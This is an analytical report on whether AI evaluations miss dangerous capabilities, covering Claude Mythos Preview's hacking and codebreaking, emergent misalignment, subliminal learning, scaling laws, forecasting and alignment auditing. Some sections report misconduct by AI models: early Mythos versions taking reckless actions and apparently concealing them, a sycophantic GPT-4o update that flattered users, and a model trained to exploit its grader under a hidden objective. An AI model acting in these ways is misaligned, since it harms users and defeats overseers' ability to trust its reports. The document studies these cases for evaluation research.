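Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to independent experts. If the justification is inadequate, development should stop, even if the model has passed every test. They would still keep the evaluations, because they give information about what models can do.

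No developer seems to have published a direct reply to the proposal, and none of the three companies has adopted it in full. Anthropic comes closest to the rule about stopping, but only for very capable models and under certain conditions. For example, if it were clearly ahead of its competitors, it would delay development until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe.

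AI companies have moved towards what the two papers recommend, though not necessarily because of them. Since April 2025, OpenAI has treated the result of any single elicitation effort as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and it promises to reassess its tests as techniques improve. Anthropic made a related change in October 2024, shortly before the first paper appeared. It stopped relying on tests specified in advance, which it said might miss emerging risks, and began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Its 2026 policy also requires regular risk reports that explain how the company chose its threat models, so outsiders can criticise that choice, which they could not do from test scores alone.

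Google DeepMind tries to test models with the tools and computing power that others are likely to use, and sets alerts below its critical levels to leave a buffer. For AI research, it also argues that other groups are unlikely to work much harder than Google does at getting a model to speed up the research, so the company can learn a lot from whether its own research is accelerating. This is a good answer to the worry about weak elicitation, but only for capabilities that the developer itself wants to use as fully as possible, so it would not work for biological weapons.

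Evaluators still have to infer from a model's failure on the tests that it is safe. Google DeepMind considers a model acceptable for release if it reaches none of the listed levels, because it should then lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. That follows only if the list, the proxy tasks and the elicitation were all adequate. The companies have done most to improve elicitation, which is the easiest part to improve with more effort and mostly involves parameter errors. They also promise to keep looking for other dangers, but this gives little idea of how much they have missed.

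Asking developers to declare their assumptions would not solve this by itself, because a company could simply declare that it had considered all relevant threats. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a more demanding review, in which assessors ask what information is missing and which assumptions exclude other interpretations of a result. It also warns that completing a checklist is not enough to show that a test supports a claim.

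OpenAI decided in August 2026 that its framework was too narrow, after models under test had broken into another company's systems and early results had suggested that Astra might be Critical. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised a revision that would go beyond the existing rules, with closer monitoring, stronger evidence of alignment and tighter security throughout training. Some of these changes could limit the damage from an unlisted capability, but OpenAI did not announce any additions to the framework's list of capabilities.

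## Have AI models shown capabilities or behaviours that no test was looking for?

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that one extra sentence could more than quadruple the arithmetic score of a model that people were already using. When each answer from text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, began with "Let's think step by step", the model's score on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems with several steps, rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. Its score on the harder GSM8K rose from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent. Other researchers had already achieved large gains by showing models a few worked examples, and text-davinci-002 reached 93 per cent on MultiArith when given eight. Nobody had changed the model, so the low scores were a parameter error caused by weak elicitation.

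An unmodelled pathway would be an ability or habit that appeared in a model although no test covered it. The hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the best-known candidate but a poor example, because many people were testing for hacking.

### The cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to, and could turn them into exploits (working attacks). Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit overnight and had a complete one by morning.

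This was a sharp change from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos, the new model succeeded 181 times. They also run their models on about a thousand open-source projects and grade the worst failure each model can cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached at most level 3, on one occasion, while Mythos reached level 5, complete control of the program, on ten targets.

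Anthropic says it "did not explicitly train" the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme giving selected organisations access to Mythos for defence, gives a similar explanation. This is plausible, since a programmer who understands exactly why a piece of software is unsafe already knows a good deal about how to attack it.

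But Anthropic had trained an earlier model for part of the skill. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025) describes the hacking abilities of earlier Claude models as by-products of making them generally useful, but reports that a small research team deliberately made Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching flaws. The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as training in advanced exploitation. Carlini and colleagues now say that the improvements that help a model patch flaws also help it exploit them. If any of that earlier work carried over to Mythos, training meant to improve defensive skills also improved the model's offensive ones.

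The general direction was not a surprise either. The October post warned that progress "could become quite fast". Carlini, Lucas and colleagues had used Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, and in February 2026 they wrote that models might soon exceed the speed and scale of expert human researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute had been tracking cyber capabilities since 2023, and describes Mythos as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. IAPS's policy briefing *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a British government estimate that these capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

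Forecasts of the jump in the ability to exploit flaws are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research group that examined whether the claims about Mythos were exaggerated, warns against confusing the ability to find flaws with the ability to exploit them. As late as March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The statement described only that model and made no prediction about the next. Anthropic was already using an early version of Mythos internally at the time.

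Evaluators did have tests for hacking, but many were too easy for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that Mythos solved all 35 of the puzzles Anthropic used from Cybench, a set drawn from security competitions, in each of ten attempts. It also reports that Mythos scored 83 per cent on CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws in real software, against 67 per cent for Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only the CyberGym result would have expected a moderate improvement over Opus 4.6.

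*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that no public test of exploitation was hard enough for Mythos when Anthropic announced it. Two harder tests appeared within weeks: ExploitBench, which OpenAI later used on GPT-6 Astra, and ExploitGym, a collection of 898 known flaws. On ExploitBench, Mythos took full control of the target in 21 of 41 cases, while no other model did so in the same set-up. On ExploitGym, Mythos successfully exploited the intended flaw 157 times, compared with 15 times for Opus 4.6.

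Anthropic's evaluators were already testing for the right ability. When the model exceeded what the standard tests could measure, they set it to work on real software. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, and the company announced the findings six weeks later, without an outsider having to discover the danger first.

More worryingly, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though the company tested for them. Anthropic states that the policy did not require it to withhold Mythos. Managers chose to limit access anyway, but under more commercial pressure they could have released the model without breaking the policy.

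### Breaking encryption

Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes and ciphers, comes closer to being a capability that evaluators left out. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that Mythos had worked out. One halves the effective key strength of HAWK, a method of signing digital messages that the US standards agency, NIST, was considering as protection against future quantum computers. The other targets a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. CyberScoop reports that neither finding affects software now in use.

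Experts had studied HAWK for more than two years. According to The Decoder, Mythos found its attack in 60 hours, directed by a theoretical computer scientist who did not specialise in this kind of cryptography and whose work was mostly project management. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, puts the cost at about $100,000 and reports that the main human contribution was encouraging the model to keep going until it had something worth publishing.

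HAWK belongs to a family of systems that get their security from lattices, regular grids of points in very many dimensions. Some lattice problems appear to be hard even for quantum computers, so cryptographers hope to rely on them. The attack uses a property of HAWK's lattice that the experts had missed. According to CyberScoop, HAWK's keys would have to be twice as long to give the same security as before.

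None of the three companies' frameworks described earlier lists cryptanalysis separately, though an evaluator could fit it under an existing heading. Part of OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks concerns new kinds of attack, and a broken cipher could lead to one. Anthropic's threshold for automated research extends beyond AI, so it could reasonably include codebreaking. But Anthropic tests only AI research under that heading, and the cyber tests in its system card cover flaws in software and networks, whereas a cipher can be weak even if the programs that use it have no mistakes.

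The designers of HAWK heard about the attack in June, three to four months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos. The researchers produced CryptanalysisBench, a test of whether language models can do this kind of cryptanalysis, alongside the attack as part of the same project.

Even if evaluators had added cryptanalysis to their list of tests in early 2026, they might not have found the ability. Mythos at first refused the AES task. During the work on HAWK, one copy of the model rejected an idea as infeasible, and a second copy made it work. An evaluator who stopped after an hour or two without a result would probably have concluded that Mythos could not do original cryptanalysis.

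The companies' published lists omit this ability, but people have worried about codebreakers for as long as they have used codes, and NIST invites experts to attack proposed systems for that reason. Anthropic's researchers found the ability because they thought to look for it. They were also lucky that the first targets were a candidate system and a weakened cipher, which gave designers time to respond.

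### Insecure code and general misconduct

The cases that involve behaviour fit the idea of an unmodelled pathway better. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several well-behaved models (trained them further) on a small, specialised set of examples in which an AI assistant wrote code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful replies to general questions unrelated to programming.

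Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model made for programming. It also describes two comparisons that help narrow down the cause.

The first version used secure code, and the misconduct did not appear, so further training on code was not enough to produce it. The second used insecure code in an educational setting, such as a lesson about security, and again the misconduct did not appear. This suggests that the flawed code was not responsible by itself. The apparent purpose of the code seems to matter, in that a model that learns to give people unsafe code without a good reason also becomes worse in other ways.

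A company that fine-tunes a model for programming and tests only its code could miss changes in the model's answers on other subjects. Similarly, if a restaurant taught a new cook to use cheap ingredients without telling the customers, and the cook then started stealing from the till, an inspector who examined only the food would miss the theft. Before 2025, the company had little reason to think that a flaw in the code would affect answers about anything else.

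GPT-4o had been in public use since May 2024, months before anyone published a finding of this weakness. Researchers outside OpenAI discovered it by experiment. Narrow training changed the models' general conduct in a new way, but it need not have given them a new ability, since they could presumably have written something toxic before.

The omission is fairly easy to correct, because an evaluator can notice the misconduct without knowing which training data caused it. Asking a model a wide range of ordinary questions after each round of training would catch many such changes, much as the physicists' energy balance allowed for nuclear reactions they had not listed. This works only if the misconduct appears in the answers to those questions often enough for someone to see it.

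### A preference passed on through numbers

Subliminal learning is stranger. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model could pass a trait to another through data with no visible connection to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment to find out when it works. The procedure is as follows:

1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
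2. They throw away any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, and collect 100 answers to each.

One set of trials used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, as the student and the wolf as the animal. The share of the model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 per cent before the training to 50.4 per cent afterwards, although the training data contained only numbers.

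The effect depended heavily on an instruction given to the student. In both training and testing, each conversation began by telling the student that it was Qwen and a helpful assistant. When Nief and colleagues tested the same student without that instruction, the share of answers that mentioned wolves fell to 12.9 per cent.

The effect also depended on how Nief and colleagues fine-tuned the student. They used LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original unchanged. A setting called the rank determines how complex this addition can be. The effect usually grew with the rank up to a point and then shrank. In another set of trials, with a standing instruction that named ChatGPT instead of Qwen, 97.9 per cent of answers mentioned wolves at rank 8 but only 17.9 per cent at rank 256. When they trained the whole model, the effect disappeared.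 They never passed on a preference for dolphins, and found no effect in Llama 3.1, another open model.

They could partly locate the trait. Most of the preference returned when they switched on the trained addition only at the word "Qwen" in the standing instruction, and very little remained when they switched it on everywhere except at that word. The student seems to have learned to connect the preference with a piece of text that was present throughout its training.

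Nief and colleagues call the phenomenon a fragile artefact and an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Their work usefully corrects the idea that any model's quirks will spread through anything it writes. A fragile effect can still be common, however. Many developers use LoRA, and Nief and colleagues transmitted more animal preferences with it than Cloud and colleagues had. Cloud's team also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI has not published the details of its method, so the results from Nief and colleagues may not apply there.

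This is an unmodelled pathway for anyone who checks training data by reading it. A filter that removes every word about wolves, however strict, will still pass a list of numbers. Evaluators could also miss the trait afterwards. Someone who tested the Qwen student without its usual instruction would have seen 12.9 per cent instead of 50.4, and might have concluded that little had happened. The monitors after Ivy Mike had the same problem, because their instruments worked but were not where the fallout had gone.

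The practical danger is still uncertain. A preference for wolves is harmless, and these experiments do not show how often a harmful trait would spread in ordinary development, where teams mix data from many sources.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

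OpenAI had tested the update in several ways. Automated tests covered mathematics, programming, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests mainly covered harm by malicious users, but also the model's answers to questions about subjects such as suicide. For its most capable models, the company also checked whether a release could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Experts inside the company talked to it at length.

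None of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy, though the company was at least partly aware of the danger. Its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Their work was not yet part of the release process.

Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. Managers weighed these impressions against good test scores and satisfied users and released the update, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. By Sunday, two days after the release was complete, early use and complaints had made the problem obvious. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

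OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably rewarded flattery, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together, the changes also weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. The team had tested the combined version too, so it could have found the interaction. But the users who tried that version were giving the same sort of approval that had helped cause the problem, so their reaction was a poor check.

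Sycophancy was an unmodelled pathway, like the stratospheric debris at Bikini. OpenAI's staff knew about it, but none of the tests that could stop a release covered it. They also had a warning and overruled it, which in one respect is worse than forecasting with no information. The company has promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the quantitative results look good.

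### Reckless actions during internal use

Mythos also had a behaviour problem, though Anthropic had been looking for one. Before letting its staff use an early version widely, the company held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage internal systems, which it had never done for an earlier model. Mythos passed, and staff got access on 24 February.

On rare occasions during a later period of monitored use, Mythos took reckless steps to finish difficult tasks set by users. In even rarer cases, it seemed to hide what it had done. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only during this period. All the severe incidents involved early versions, and Anthropic says the final model is much better behaved.

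The review covered the right kind of danger but provided too little opportunity to find it. A behaviour that occurs once in many thousands of tasks may well not appear in a day of testing, particularly if it tends to occur during long jobs on a real network. The problem was a weak test, so this case does not belong with the pathways that nobody modelled.

### How representative are the cases?

Nobody can work out from these cases how often evaluators miss something, because researchers write papers about surprises and rarely report that a model has been in use for a year without showing any ability beyond those evaluators had listed. The handful of published misses could have come from fifty judgements or fifty thousand.

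The sample also leaves out misses that nobody has noticed and misses that a company noticed but kept private. Several of the cases are public only because OpenAI and Anthropic described their own mistakes in some detail. Anthropic also says that, late in its assessment of Mythos, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model, and that it is not confident it found them all. Companies that publish less may have missed more than these two did, or less.

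The lists of dangerous capabilities have worked fairly well so far. British government evaluators were measuring hacking skills three years before Mythos, and OpenAI was already checking for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Anthropic asked people with doctorates in biology to construct catastrophic scenarios with Mythos's help, and none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Partly for that reason, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel weapons. If that conclusion is right, the evaluators tested for the right danger and correctly found that the model was not there yet. Successes like this attract little attention, so they will always be under-represented next to cases like Mythos.

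The behavioural cases are also weaker evidence about capability evaluations than they first appear. GPT-4o could have written flattery on request before the April update. The update changed how often it flattered people who had not asked for it, so even a perfect capability test might have given the same result before and after. These cases show that developers can overlook how training changes a model, which matters for any decision to release one, but they do not show that a list of dangerous capabilities was incomplete.

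Cryptanalysis is therefore the only one of these cases in which a model had a potentially dangerous ability that the companies' lists did not name, though it belongs to an old and familiar field. Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning are better examples of pathways that people had not thought of, but they concern models' behaviour rather than their abilities. No one has yet published a case of an AI model with a dangerous capability of a kind that no expert had considered. This could be because such capabilities are rare, or because today's models are not capable enough to have them. It could also be because people find capabilities mostly by looking for them, as the researchers who set Mythos to work on HAWK did, and nobody can look for something they have not thought of.

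## How well can the size of a capability gain be forecast?

Evaluators already had tests for hacking when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, but the model's skill at it was a surprise. Forecasters can identify the right capability and still greatly underestimate or overestimate its level, as the Castle forecasters did with most of their yields. AI developers can predict a large model's training loss fairly well before they train it, but they are much worse at predicting what a model with that loss will be able to do.

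### Scaling laws

During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then averaging over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Some researchers call this log-perplexity.

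In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which showed that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computation, or compute. With the best choice of model size, the curve was roughly

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the compute in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and C₀ is a constant that the researchers fitted to their data. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent.

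A developer can train a few models with little compute, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to predict the loss of a larger model before training it. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

The 2020 paper mistakenly advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and much less on extra text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the error lasted partly because it made little difference until training runs became very large. The xenon at Hanford had gone unnoticed for a similar reason.

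A scaling law also predicts loss from compute, whereas people usually want a forecast for a date. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR (Cotra and Denain 2026), calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

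GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a loss of 0.904. Extending the slower trend from there would have predicted a loss of about 0.85 by November 2026. OpenAI's newest model then, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a loss of 0.761, which the slower trend would not have reached until late 2030.

Part of the change may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord, who co-wrote the 2008 paper on flawed risk estimates, suspects this. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of text.

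### From loss to ability

Mowshowitz also points out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Over the same period, OpenAI's models improved from 126 to 153 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so a forecaster who watched only the loss would have seen almost no progress.

Most of that improvement came from later training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. He is now chief science officer at Anthropic, which keeps its own version of Epoch's index with somewhat different scores. The table's figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news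 report on Kaplan's article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 clearly has the lowest loss of the three, but o3 scores 12 points higher. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

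Loss is still useful because it does not reach a ceiling as a test score does, and Kaplan agrees that it can forecast how strong a model will be straight after pretraining. But even Pachocki, who wants developers to adopt it as a shared measure, cannot use it to predict specific abilities. He expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but admits, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

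OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. The company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, or about a year and a half at the old rate. So Pachocki can roughly predict when the gain will come, but he cannot say which capabilities it will bring. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about the losses OpenAI has already reached, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. His claim is sweeping, but nobody seems to have published such a prediction.

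### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities could not be predicted from smaller models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Small versions of GPT-3, for example, got almost no arithmetic problems right, but a larger version began to solve them.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that these jumps came mostly from researchers' choice of metric. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and is marked correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

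| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's accuracy on each part of an answer could rise steadily with scale while the share of answers it got entirely right stayed near zero for years and then shot up. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, the curves they examined became much smoother. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

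This helps a forecaster who can measure the steps separately. It is less reassuring to someone worried about harm, because every step of an attack usually has to work. If an exploit needed 20 steps, raising a model's success rate on each step from 80 to 95 per cent would raise its success rate on the whole exploit from about 1 per cent to about 36 per cent. Something like this could explain why Mythos turned so many more Firefox flaws into working exploits than its predecessor did, though nobody seems to have tested the idea.

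Later work found that the choice of metric does not explain every jump in performance. Researchers trained models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same text and found that models with the same loss did about equally well on a task, whatever their size. On some tasks, though, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

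Researchers can often predict how much probability a model will give to the right answer on a multiple-choice test. But Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that the score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong choices, which is much harder to predict.

Both sides of the original dispute were therefore partly right. Many jumps come from how the tests are scored, but a forecaster still has to find a smooth measure before the jump happens, and some abilities may not have one.

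### Forecasts and results

Experts have sometimes been wrong about what models could already do. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity specialists and skilled general forecasters when AI would match a team of expert virologists on a test of practical knowledge. The typical answer was 2030 or later, but testing in 2025 suggested that a model had already done it. A good test score does not show that a model could do a virologist's job, but participants were asked to forecast only the test result.

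FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, shows how quickly AI models can go from failing nearly all of a test's problems to solving nearly all of them. The best score on its hardest part, Tier 4, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent in early 2026 and that the company's Fable 5 reached 88 per cent that June.

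The improvement looks more gradual on Epoch's index, where Opus 4.5 scored 150 and Fable 5 scored 162.5, a difference equal to about eleven months of progress at the usual rate. Scores on a test of fixed difficulty barely change while the problems are far too hard for the models, then climb steeply once the models can solve some of them, and become uninformative again near 100 per cent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a similar example from METR, which could say only that Mythos managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because METR's tasks did not get much longer than that.

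Epoch AI found that the best score on the index itself has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this kind of reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, compared with the previous high of 169 by GPT-6 Astra.

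At 14 points a year, a five-point gain should take a little over four months, but only 67 days had passed since Astra's release on 3 September. Fable 5.2 scored 2.4 points above the 171.6 that the trend predicted as the best score by then.

That miss is small enough that measurement error alone could account for it, since Epoch's 90 per cent ranges for recent leading models extend about three points either side of the score. The comparison with Fable 5 is more informative, because the best score rose by 11.5 points in the five months after that model's release, while the trend implied a rise of just under six. Even this comparison is a little uncertain, because Epoch recalculates all the scores as it adds models and tests, and old scores can shift by a few points, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index.

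Since June, progress therefore seems to have been about twice as fast as the trend. Whether that will continue depends on the cause. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written about the earlier jump with Mythos, suggests several possible causes, including an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating. AI might also be making Anthropic's researchers more productive, in which case progress could continue to accelerate.

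nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer whose thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) is still running, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both companies may have had the same one-off boost from training reasoning models, with Anthropic getting it later. On that view the new rate should hold steady. The difference matters a good deal to a forecaster. From 174 in November 2026, the best score would reach 188 a year later at the old rate and about 201 at the recent one, and higher still if AI is speeding up the research.

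Forecasters can test their curves on data left out of the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and compared how well each predicted the held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Such tests are a fair way to choose among curves, but they cannot help much when the next change has a cause absent from the past data.

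### Forecasts that were too high

Many forecasts have overestimated AI progress, though people remember the underestimates better. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later there was a shortage of radiologists. Software had become good at reading some kinds of scan, but that is only part of a radiologist's job.

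Extrapolating from a single impressive model can also overestimate later gains. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated what would happen if the jump with Mythos marked a new rate, with the length of task that a model could complete doubling every month. By the end of 2026, models would be completing tasks that take a person more than five years of full-time work. The article called this unlikely, and the index supports that judgement. Eight months of progress in two is four times the usual rate. If the best score had risen that fast after Fable 5, it would have reached about 186 by 9 November, while the old trend would have given about 168. The actual score was about 174, somewhat closer to the old trend.

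### How much compute did the models use?

Forecasting from compute requires knowing how much the developers used, and outsiders have often had to guess. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. Two days earlier, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) had put the figure for leading models at roughly 10²⁷.

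If outsiders think a developer used ten times as much compute on a model as it did, they also underestimate how efficiently the developer used compute by a factor of ten. They may then expect progress to stall when data centres stop growing, and give too little attention to developers with smaller data centres.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, however. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶. Nesov had estimated 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models and lowered the estimate after the announcement.

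The disclosure also matters for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which use 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models. A developer could therefore release one of the most capable models in the world without exceeding that threshold. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a company might remain at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. It would still need a great deal of compute for experiments and generating training data, but a threshold for single runs does not count all of it.

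Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this could burden smaller companies and give the richest laboratories an advantage.

Any fixed compute threshold relies on a forecast that a model dangerous enough to regulate will need at least that much compute. Nesov guesses that new techniques in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. If that happened every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and the lower threshold would also be out of date.

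## What can evaluators do about capabilities they have not thought of?

A trend line can predict an ability only if somebody already measures it. To find abilities that nobody measures yet, evaluators can search more widely than their threat models suggest. No search finds everything, so they can also add protections that would still help if they had missed something.

### Using one model to test another

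*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a way to look for abilities without listing them first. One AI model, called the scientist, invents tasks for another, called the subject. (Both can be copies of the same model.) They work in a loop:

1. The scientist reads some of the tasks already in an archive and writes a new one, with instructions and a way of scoring the answer.
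2. The subject attempts several versions of the task, each with different data.
3. A program marks the answers if the task has a definite solution. Otherwise an AI model acts as judge, since it is often easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one.
4. A model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive. If it is different enough to be interesting, it goes into the archive with its result, and the scientist can build on it in later rounds.

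Researchers ran the loop on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. The loop produced thousands of distinct tasks, which the researchers grouped into dozens of areas of ability and failure. When people graded some of the same answers, they mostly agreed with the AI judge.

The loop uses mainly computing time, so it can test for far more abilities than a team writing tests by hand. It is best at finding abilities that are missing from the evaluators' list but show up in short tasks. It would probably have missed the attack on the HAWK signature system, which took Claude Mythos Preview 60 hours.

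The scientist can also propose only what occurs to it, and it may share some of the evaluators' blind spots because it has learned from much the same books and websites. Somebody still has to decide which of several thousand results matter. Skill at an odd kind of puzzle might be harmless or might be the missing step in an attack, and evaluators cannot tell which from the score alone.

### Audits by AI agents

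An auditor starts with a model that may have something wrong with it and tries to find out what. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could do this. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting flaws in the system that graded its answers, and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the aim. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

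Bricken, Wang and colleagues then had AI agents look for the hidden aim in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). An agent working alone identified it in 13 per cent of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

Agents are cheap enough to run repeatedly, so even a low success rate can be useful. If attempts were independent, ten would have about a 75 per cent chance of producing at least one success. But copies of the same agent tend to try the same ideas, and someone has to distinguish the correct finding from the wrong ones.

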